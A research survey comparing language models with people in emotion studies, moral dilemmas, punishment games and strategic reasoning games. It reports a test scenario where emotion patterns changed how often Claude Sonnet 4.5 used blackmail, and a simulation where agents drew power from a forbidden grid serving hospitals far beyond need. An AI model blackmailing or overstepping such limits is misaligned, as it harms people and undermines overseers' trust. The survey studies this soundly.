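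Qwen3's written reasoning suggests that prompts mostly produce the first kind of effect. After an emotional prompt, it reasoned calmly and used the emotion as a premise, for example reasoning that it should choose an option because it was supposed to be afraid. This would explain why it never gambled, since a simple rule that frightened people avoid risk ignores the odds. When Tak and colleagues altered its activity, the reasoning itself became emotional. They call the response to prompts "thinking about emotion" and the response to altered activity "emotional thinking".

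An emotional tone is weak evidence of an emotional state, though. Adding the internal pattern for fear might make the model write as a frightened character would, much as a novelist can without being afraid.

A better test is to describe a situation that would cause an emotion without naming the emotion. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small open models imagine a scene that would make someone angry, happy, sad or anxious. The models then played the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks and has to learn which decks lose money in the long run. Two decks pay $100 per card but carry heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 and yield a net gain.

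Mood changes how quickly people learn the gambling task. In the models, the imagined scenes had no significant effect on average. Anger made some models less sensitive to penalties, and in the early rounds it sometimes made them settle on a few decks too soon. These exceptions deserve some attention because the set-up gave the models no indication of how an angry player should draw cards. But the weak overall result suggests that much of the effect in earlier studies came from naming the emotion. The comparison with those studies is imperfect, since the gambling task has no other player to be angry with.

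The strongest evidence for something beyond role-play comes from a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used the stories to find internal patterns for those emotion words. The patterns also became active when no one mentioned an emotion. For instance, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger as the painkiller dose in a user's message rose from safe to dangerous, even when the user claimed to feel great.

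These patterns affect what the model does. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores follow the usual chess formula, the model would choose an activity it had previously picked half the time over another about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile". The patterns also changed how often the model used blackmail in a test scenario.

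Sofroniew and colleagues call this a functional emotion, meaning a pattern of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by an internal representation of that emotion. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. A representation of anger also doesn't have to work as anger does in a person, and in one respect it seems not to.

The patterns reflect whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, including the user's emotions and those of characters in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting signal of how a particular speaker feels but found no convincing one. The model can still recover that emotion from earlier text.

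In a repeated game, a person who has been cheated may stay angry for several rounds. A model that works like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would instead have to reconstruct its anger from the record of play each time it moves. In EAI's repeated games, the researchers help it do this by asking the model to name its emotion after every round and adding the answer to the record. Any anger that lasts into the next round may therefore come as much from that note as from the model.

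## Do they act as people do in ethical dilemmas?

Language models often agree with people about what matters in an ethical dilemma, but they don't reliably choose as people do. Judging whether an act is wrong, choosing between two acts and giving up money to uphold a norm are different tasks, and a model can resemble people on one but not another. Models' verdicts can change with the wording of a question, and many models apply a stricter rule than people do when punishing unfairness. When a model plays an agent, it sometimes does something its prompt describes as a major ethical violation.

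### Judging whether an act is wrong

EAI showed that telling a model how it feels can change how it divides money in games. Mozikov and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to test whether emotion also changes moral judgment. They had models label scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as "wrong" or "not wrong" and compared the labels with an answer key.

Anger and fear led the Llama 2 models to judge almost every act to be wrong. As a result, their accuracy rose sharply on wrong acts but was poor on harmless ones, and it fell overall.

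In an invented example, a model is tested on 50 wrong acts and 50 harmless ones. It normally labels 40 of each correctly, or 80%. When told it is angry, it calls 49 of the wrong acts wrong, but also 41 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is now 98% on wrong acts and 18% on harmless acts, or 58% overall. The model has become much worse at telling the two apart, but anyone who looked only at the wrong acts would think its moral judgment had improved.

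Emotion also made other models' labels one-sided. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus became less accurate under all five emotions, and GPT-4o under all except happiness, while GPT-4 improved slightly. The researchers compared the models' labels with an answer key, not with labels from angry or frightened people, so these results can't show whether the models' judgments changed as people's would.

The researchers also asked the models to choose between two actions, using a second dataset called MoralChoice. Most models did well when one action was clearly better, though anger and disgust made the Llama models, OpenChat and Claude 3 Opus do somewhat worse. When neither action was clearly better, the researchers gave credit for avoiding a direct choice. Emotional prompts generally made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose more often, which lowered their scores, and made GPT-4o choose less often, which raised its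 score. This scoring measures caution more than resemblance to people, who may well pick a side when asked.

### Choosing between two acts

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested the early models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they tended to hold these preferences more rigidly. However, *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's in the trolley problem and similar dilemmas.

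Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked models to imitate people's decisions or advise on them. The first experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The researchers gave these models 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

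A representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same 22 problems. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for letting harm happen over causing it by acting. Cheung and colleagues found this bias again in a second experiment with 474 people and in a third with 491, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

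404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

This makes it risky to call a model more altruistic than people without saying what the altruistic choice required. A researcher who asked only about leaving a meeting to help a roommate might find that the models behave much like people, while one who asked only about staying in an unpleasant job that helps others might find them almost perfectly selfless.

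The models also tended to answer "no", regardless of which choice "no" stood for. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you help?" 40% of the time and yes to "Do you refuse to help?" 30% of the time. It then chooses to help in 40% of cases under the first wording and 70% under the second, a gap of 30 percentage points caused by wording alone. In the Reddit dilemmas, this gap averaged 4.6 points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

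Both biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that in the fourth experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

### What does a "no" measure?

A tendency to say "no" could reflect a moral attitude or just a preference for the word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the second. It found that somewhat older models leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. In English, replacing the neutral answers A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

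In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the possible causes of this bias in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. Huang varied the wording of the question and the order of the options, and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course of action about 91 percentage points more often when endorsing it meant answering "no" than when it meant answering "yes". The figure is approximate because Huang could not use all of the model's answers. With neutral labels, Sonnet did not clearly favor rejecting a proposal. It tended to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last.

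By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had a gap of only 8 points on the ordinary yes-no test, which could be due to chance, but it favoured the affirmative answer by 42 points when the labels were neutral. A model that passes the ordinary test can therefore still be strongly biased.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, rather than answer yes or no. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's position typically varied by only about 0.14 between equivalent versions of the question. The ratings had a median correlation of 0.87 with decisions that the models stated in their own words and another model classified.

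These models therefore seem to have fairly consistent positions on the dilemmas, though a yes-no question can hide them. The flips that Cheung and colleagues found are still a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot for a one-word verdict, but they are weak evidence that the model has no stable view. Huang's experiment doesn't show whether the models have an omission bias, because Huang classified the options by whether they served the greater good or followed a moral rule, not by which one required action.

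In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer on the grounds that they had no personal feelings or moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard follow-up asking them to pick one of the options. An answer obtained this way may not measure the same thing as a person's considered choice.

### Paying to punish unfairness

The person or model loses nothing by giving any of these answers, but in a third-party punishment game, punishing someone takes money. One player divides money with another, and an observer who is unaffected by the split can pay to punish the player if it is unfair.

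Suppose Player 1 keeps 20 of 30 points and gives Player 2 the other 10. The observer has 10 points and can give up 4 of them to reduce Player 1's total to zero. If the observer accepts the division, the three players finish with 20, 10 and 10 points. If the observer punishes Player 1, they finish with 0, 10 and 6.

Punishment earns the observer nothing and doesn't compensate Player 2, so a purely selfish observer would never pay for it. The observer also faces new players each round, so it has no reason to build a reputation. As in the dictator game, the observer has no later move to predict.

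*FairMindSim* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which share several authors, compared people with models in this game. Both studies gave each simulated participant a persona based on a real participant, including age, gender and psychological test scores, and asked for reports of emotion during play.

| | Lei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
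| People | 100 | 1,017, plus 142 in a second study |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Rounds per participant | 20 | 60 |
| Player 2's share | 10% to 40% | 33% to 50% |
| Observer's cost | 1 yuan, the whole sum received that round | 0 to 9 of 10 points |
| Effect on Player 1 | Loses 3 yuan | Left with nothing |

Lei and colleagues report how many divisions each group accepted, so we can estimate how often each group punished. People punished in at most 42% of rounds (which may include rounds where they gave no answer), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in about 20%, and GPT-4o in about 70%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has a stronger sense of social justice than people. But GPT-4o is no better than the other two models as a simulated participant, because its punishment rate is further from people's than theirs are.

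Liu and colleagues found that all four of their models punished more than people did. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, so where a person would punish half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time.

Both studies tested the same January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. It punished less than people in the first study and much more than people in the second, even though the divisions in the second were less unfair. The different prices, penalties and prompts could all have contributed. In the second study, GPT-3.5 also punished more often as punishment became more expensive, so its choices did not respond sensibly to the price. Neither result seems to reflect a stable response to unfairness.

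The more recent models followed a clearer rule. Their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high however unequal the division became, whereas people punished more often as the division became more unequal. People also punished less often as the price of punishing rose, and the models responded less to price than people did. That difference is odd because the human participants had very little at stake. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost them only about one US cent.

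A model that pays for fairness in this game isn't necessarily generous in others. o3-mini punished far more than people did here, but it contributed much less than people did in the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

### Does emotion outweigh cost?

Liu and colleagues argue that the models, apart from GPT-3.5, give more weight to emotion than people do and less to cost. Both people and models rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after seeing each division. Among the unfair divisions, more unpleasant ratings went with more punishment. With cost held constant, this correlation was −0.19 for people, compared with −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini.

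The researchers also trained a program to predict each decision and measured how much each piece of information contributed to its predictions. Cost accounted for 31% of the total for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. The pleasantness rating accounted for 21% for people and more than 40% for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

These figures don't show that an emotion drove the choice. If a model rates any unequal split as wrong, that judgment could lead it both to report displeasure and to punish. As with the stated reasons in trust games, a model may also punish because that fits the feelings it has just written down.

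To test for a causal effect, Liu and colleagues removed the emotion reports. People and models both punished less without them, and the reports had a larger effect on GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than on people. The reports therefore influenced decisions, but the question itself could have caused this, because asking how someone feels about a division suggests that feelings about fairness should matter. People also punished more after reporting an emotion than after answering a maths question on the same kind of grid, so the grid itself is less likely to have caused the effect in people. That control compared two groups of people, so it provides little evidence about why the models changed.

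Lei and colleagues concluded that emotion influences people's decisions more than models', which seems to contradict the previous finding. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. They looked at how varied the reported emotions were and whether including emotion changed their estimates of each player's commitment to fairness over time. People's emotions were more varied, and their estimated commitment fluctuated much more once emotion was included. A model that reports only two feelings, and punishes whenever it reports the worse one, would look unemotional in this study because its emotions vary little, but highly emotional in the other study because its choices follow its reported emotions so closely.

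Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning models behaved more like people overall than DeepSeek-V3 did, and that GPT-3.5 behaved least like them. The researchers compare this progression to the way children learn to balance fairness against cost. But they tested only four models, so the progression could just as easily reflect differences in how the developers trained them.

### When the agent can act

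Answering a dilemma means saying what someone should do, while an agent has to make repeated decisions and deal with their consequences. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closer to testing the latter with a simulation in which four copies of a model must survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. An agent can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give power to another agent, or take 10 units from a forbidden power grid. The prompt says that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it directly harms humans and is "a major ethical violation".

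The researchers tested 11 models at three levels of power scarcity. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen2.5 72B used it often, especially when power was scarce. Qwen's four agents used the grid about 31 times per game when power was scarce and 20 times when power was plentiful. Agents almost never gave each other power, regardless of the model.

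The need to survive explains very little of the agents' use of the grid, although the study presents the dilemma as a choice between survival and harm to humans. When power was plentiful, the agents started with enough to last the whole game. When it was scarce, everyone could survive by taking 2.5 units each from the shared battery, and a single use of the grid would have given an agent 10 units. Qwen's agents took about 313 units from the grid, although four agents need only 52 to live through 13 turns. They seem to have kept using the grid, the most productive source of power, long after they had enough.

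The results show that a model can be told an act is seriously wrong and still perform it. No people played, so we can't tell from these results whether models behave worse than people.

Mohammadi and Yavari then added a message after each violation telling the agent that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. When power was scarce, this reduced Qwen's use of the grid to about 7 times per game, compared with 21 when the prompt contained similar moral directions from the start. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods worked about equally well when power was scarce (8.2 and 8.5 times), and the directions in the prompt worked better when it was plentiful. The guilt message is close to an instruction to make amends, so the change in behaviour is not good evidence that the model has anything like a conscience.

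These studies give little reason to rely on a model's answer to a hypothetical dilemma to predict what it would do with real tools. Huang's models answered single questions and had no tools. Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction, yet Qwen's agents used the grid in about 60% of their possible turns under scarcity, although they could have waited. These results are only loosely comparable because the two studies tested different models. There is still reason to expect a gap, because an agent must pick an action every turn in pursuit of a goal, and a model that would condemn a harmful act when asked about it may weigh the harm differently while pursuing that goal.

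The simulation is hypothetical, since no real hospital loses power. A model that treats it as a game might be more careful with a real power grid, or it might not recognise the harm when no prompt points it out. Researchers could test this by asking a model whether an agent should use the grid, having the same model play the game, and then giving it a similar choice in a realistic task with working tools. Until they do, a model's answers to dilemmas are better evidence of which moral considerations it can recognise than of how it will act.

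## How much reasoning do they expect from an unknown opponent?

How much reasoning language models seem to expect from an unknown opponent depends on the game and often differs from how much people actually do. GPT-4 played the 11–20 money request game as if its opponent would not think strategically at all. In the beauty contest game, stronger models tend to play as if people think further ahead than they really do. Reasoning models usually think further ahead than ordinary ones, but that only helps if the opponent thinks nearly as far ahead.

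A player who has never met the opponent has no past moves to learn from and has to guess how deeply the opponent will reason. Economists describe such guesses with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other player. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. A level-3 choice suggests that the player believes the opponent is at level 2, but we can't infer from it how much further the player could have reasoned.

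### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes levels of reasoning easy to tell apart. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20, the level-0 choice, guarantees 20 shekels but can never win the bonus. The best response to an opponent who asks for 20 is to ask for 19, which earns 39, and the best response to one who asks for 19 is to ask for 18, which earns 38. With each further step, a player gives up one guaranteed shekel for a chance at the bonus.

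No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by switching. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with the probabilities in the table, and every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. For example, asking for 17 earns 17 shekels plus a 15% chance of the 20-shekel bonus, which averages 17 + 0.15 × 20 = 20.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | People | Average earnings against these people |
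|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0–14.2 |

The people were 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column is calculated from their choices. For example, someone who asks for 17 has a 30% chance of meeting a student who asked for 18.

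Most students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice with level-k reasoning. Many of those who asked for lower amounts said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as a fourth step. A very low request is therefore poor evidence of deep reasoning.

Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop at three steps because they don't expect others to take more than two. In one variant of the game they tested, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. The share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, which is consistent with them expecting more opponents to ask for 20. In a second variant, every request below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so extra steps cost nothing. Students still rarely went past three steps, and 40% chose 19.

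### How GPT-4 and its contemporaries played

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude 3 models and four Llama models each played the game 1,000 times. None of the models reproduced the students' distribution of choices.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus requested 19 practically every time. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always requested 20 in April 2024, but almost always requested 19 when the researchers repeated the test in October.

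GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and averaged 15.5. Its explanations suggest that these requests did not come from deep reasoning, even though they look as if they did. It sometimes asked for 12 because an opponent's 13 would bring its total to 32, which it wrongly described as the maximum. A level-k analysis would count a request of 12 as eight steps of reasoning, even when it came from this mistake.

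Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the models reason about two levels less deeply than a typical person. But GPT-4 may have been able to reason further than its choice of 19 suggests. In one explanation, it called asking for 20 "a common instinct", and 19 is the best response to an opponent who asks for 20. These students didn't behave as GPT-4 expected, so asking for 19 would have earned it 20.2 shekels on average against them, while a different request could have earned it 23.0.

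GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also kept asking for 19 in both variants. Gao and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to the rules as people do, which is fair, although people also chose 19 most often in both variants.

They also criticize GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet for moving to 19 when extra steps cost nothing, arguing that human choices did not change significantly in that variant. But Arad and Rubinstein report that the share of people choosing 19 rose from 12% to 40%. The two models moved in the same direction as people, but much further.

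### Prompts, examples and extra training

Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models choose more like people. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, said the task was important to their career, and told the models to take a deep breath. They also had the models play as a "human" or "rational" player, and gave them personas based on 143 American participants. None of this reproduced the distribution of human choices. GPT-4 still asked for 19 as a "human player", but asked for 20 when the prompt was in Chinese.

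When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Letting GPT-4 consult Arad and Rubinstein's paper worked better. The researchers scored the gap between the distributions of the model's choices and people's, from 0 if the two were identical to about 0.69 if they had no choices in common. With the paper, GPT-4's score fell from 0.50 to 0.13, but its choices still differed significantly from people's.

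The only exception was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on the 108 students' choices, along with reasons reconstructed from the paper. It scored 0.015, a gap too small to distinguish it statistically from the human data. GPT-3.5 scored 0.030 after the same training and was still distinguishable.

GPT-4o's success is weak evidence that it can simulate people, because the researchers tested it on the same distribution they had trained it on. A better test would use a variant of the game that was not in its training data. The test of Centaur, a model trained on data from many psychology experiments, is closer to this, and Centaur scored 0.20.

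### Do more capable models reason further?

In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who picks at random averages 50, so level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8. In equilibrium everyone picks 0.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) compared three ordinary models with three reasoning models in this game, the 11–20 game and a two-player guessing game. In the guessing game, each player aims for their own set multiple of the other's guess. For example, the first player can guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half the second's guess, while the second can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the first's. A level-1 first player expects an average guess of 300 and picks 150. A level-2 first player expects the second to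 aim for 750 but stop at the limit of 500, and so picks 250.

The table shows the average number of reasoning steps, estimated with a model related to level-k in which each player expects opponents to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

| Player | Beauty contest (two thirds) | Beauty contest (four thirds) | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
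| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

(GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play the guessing game because they almost always failed a test of choosing the best response to a known guess.)

The reasoning models mostly reasoned more deeply than the ordinary ones in the beauty contest and the guessing game. On this measure, people reasoned more deeply than every model in the 11–20 game, but a separate level-k estimate placed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about equal to people or above them. Its requests clustered at both shallow and deep levels, which the mixture method fits badly.

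The estimates for people are also sensitive to how the game is described. They were 0.00 in the standard beauty contest but 3.01 when the instructions left out the number of players.

The second column of the table suggests that some of the models' depth of reasoning comes from memory. When the winner is whoever comes closest to four thirds of the average, the same reasoning leads up to 100 instead of down to 0. All six models understood these rules and could pick the best response when they knew the other players' numbers, yet o1-preview's depth fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 4.00 to none. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down.

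Gao and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to recite the rules of each game. The models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. Reciting the rules doesn't prove that a model plays from memory, but the two results together make it likely that memory helps.

A model can also reach a high estimated depth by solving the game without modelling its opponent. With only two players and a target of two thirds, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. o1-preview's estimated depth was highest in this game, at 7.09 steps.

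Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated reasoning depth for 22 models in 13 games. Their method allows for mistakes by treating a move worth one point more than another as *e*^*λ* times as likely, where *λ* measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs and rises with reasoning depth. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, but smaller models sometimes matched or beat them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some weaker models but could distract stronger ones.

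Jia and colleagues also found that GPT-4o reasoned more deeply when given a persona with female traits than one with male traits. The persona gives no information about the opponent, so a model that was adjusting its depth of reasoning to the opponent should not have played differently.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Kader and Lee compared prompts that described more and less sophisticated opponents, so these results don't show whether a model would choose a different depth of reasoning for a child than for a professor of game theory. People do adjust to their opponent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that they play the beauty contest differently against language models than against other people.

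### Is the level fixed?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that training ties each type of game to a level of reasoning, which the model retrieves and sticks to instead of working out a suitable depth. The evidence comes from six Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

In the beauty contest, each model size picked mostly one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Guesses generally fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model picked 44.44 at every temperature. This is 100 × ⅔ × ⅔, the limit a player reaches by ruling out every number above 66.7, the highest possible target, and then every number above 44.4, the highest possible target if nobody guesses above 66.7. Because 44.44 isn't one of the level-k numbers, the largest model may have been using a different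 method, which makes it hard to say that size determines a model's level.

The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 1 when the researcher compressed it to 4 bits per parameter and about 45 at 8 bits. The guess of 1 was a side effect of compression, although it looks like nearly perfect strategic reasoning.

The case for a fixed level of reasoning also relies on a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it did not cut its contribution in a known final round.

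These results show rigid play, but the public goods game is a weak test of how much reasoning models expect from other players, because giving nothing earns the most whatever the others do. The claim also may not hold for newer models. In Affonso's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Expecting people to be too rational

A model can also misjudge how people make decisions that involve no opponent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The human data covered 9,831 problems. For example, many people would prefer a certain $5 to a 60% chance of $10, although the gamble is worth $6 on average.

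When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it mostly predicted that people would take whichever option was worth more on average. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When it predicted monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo's predictions much more rational but hardly more accurate. Their correlation with the rule rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while their correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. Their average squared error also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160, because the predictions made with reasoning were all-or-nothing. If 65% of people take a gamble, a prediction that everyone will take it gets the majority right but overestimates the share by 35 percentage points.

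People also overestimate how rationally others choose. In a second task, Liu and colleagues had models judge how strongly someone's choices revealed a liking for a particular sweet. For instance, choosing it over two other sweets together reveals a stronger liking than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. Earlier research had found that people make these judgments as if others choose almost perfectly rationally, and GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. The models therefore seem to make the same assumption about people that people make about each other, which could make a wrong prediction sound convincing.

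GPT-4's play in the 11–20 game doesn't fit a general tendency to overestimate people. Asking for 19 wins the bonus only if the opponent asks for the safe 20, and just 6% of the students did. A model may assume that people calculate averages correctly without assuming that they think about what other players will do.

### When deeper reasoning makes a worse forecast

In the beauty contest, by contrast, models seem to expect more reasoning from people than people actually do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which models guessed about 18, compared with about 37 for people. The target is two-thirds of the average guess, so if people average 37, the right guess is about 25. A guess of 18 would be right only if they averaged 27.

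Even so, 18 is closer to the target than the average human guess is. Much deeper reasoning gives a worse guess. Level 2 misses the target by about 2, level 3 by about 10, and the equilibrium guess of 0 by about 25. A guess of 0 is correct against perfectly rational opponents but is a very poor forecast of how people play.

In the 11–20 game, going from level 3 to level 5 also lowers average earnings, from 23.0 shekels to 16.2 against Arad and Rubinstein's students. A player who randomises according to the equilibrium earns about 20.3, barely more than the 20 anyone can get without thinking about the opponent.

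A model that perfectly copied the students' distribution of requests, as the specially trained GPT-4o nearly did, would also earn about 20.3 against them. To earn 23, it would have to predict that 18 is a common request and then ask for 17 every time, which no population of real students would do.

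## Can they work out an opponent's strategy from its moves?

Some recent models can exploit patterns in an opponent's moves, and a few do it better than people. GPT-5, for example, scored higher than people did when playing rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reason up to two steps ahead. It is much less clear that models can work out what an opponent believes. When researchers asked the newer GPT-5.4 what its opponent expected, its answers were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

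To find out what a model learns from an opponent's past moves, researchers have examined its choices, its answers to direct questions and the notes it keeps.

### Inferring a player's reasoning from its choices

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 LLM agents play one of two games against computer algorithms. The agents were repeated runs of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model.

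The first was the inspection game, which lasts 150 rounds. The player is an employee who works or shirks, and the algorithm is an employer who inspects or doesn't. The researchers' formulas imply that the employee earns the same reward for working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore the share of rounds in which the employee chose correctly. An employee who flips a coin averages 0.5 whatever the employer does.

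To find out how a player was reasoning, the researchers wrote down several possible ways of choosing as formulas and checked which one best predicted the player's actual choices. These formulas are called cognitive models. There were three main candidates:

- In reward learning, the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the opponent.
- In fictitious play, the player estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses the best response.
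- In influence play, the player also considers how its own last move will change what the employer expects.

Influence play updates *p*, the player's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect, after every round:

new *p* = *p* + *η*(*P* − *p*) + *κ*(*Q* − *q*)

Here *P* is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and *Q* is 1 if the player worked and 0 if it shirked. *q* is the player's guess at how likely the employer thought the player was to work. The weights *η* and *κ* determine how strongly the player reacts to each surprise. If *κ* is zero, the formula becomes fictitious play.

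Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.2 and both weights are 0.3. The player works and the employer inspects. Under fictitious play, *p* falls to 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. Another inspection now looks likely, so the player works again. Under influence play, the player also reasons that the employer did not expect it to work and will now be less likely to inspect. That adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so *p* becomes 0.59 and the player shirks. Over 150 rounds, many such differences can show which formula fits a player better.

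Reward learning and fictitious play are harder to tell apart in this game. Working is the better choice exactly when the employer inspects, so after every round both formulas push the next choice in the same direction, differing only in how far and for how long.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as employees

The researchers tested every model except GPT-5 with both an ordinary prompt and social chain-of-thought, the prompt from Akata and colleagues' experiments that asks the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They ran GPT-5, a reasoning model, at medium reasoning effort.

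| Player | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 5% | Reward learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 47% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1% | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | – | None |
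| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.448 | 23% | Influence play |

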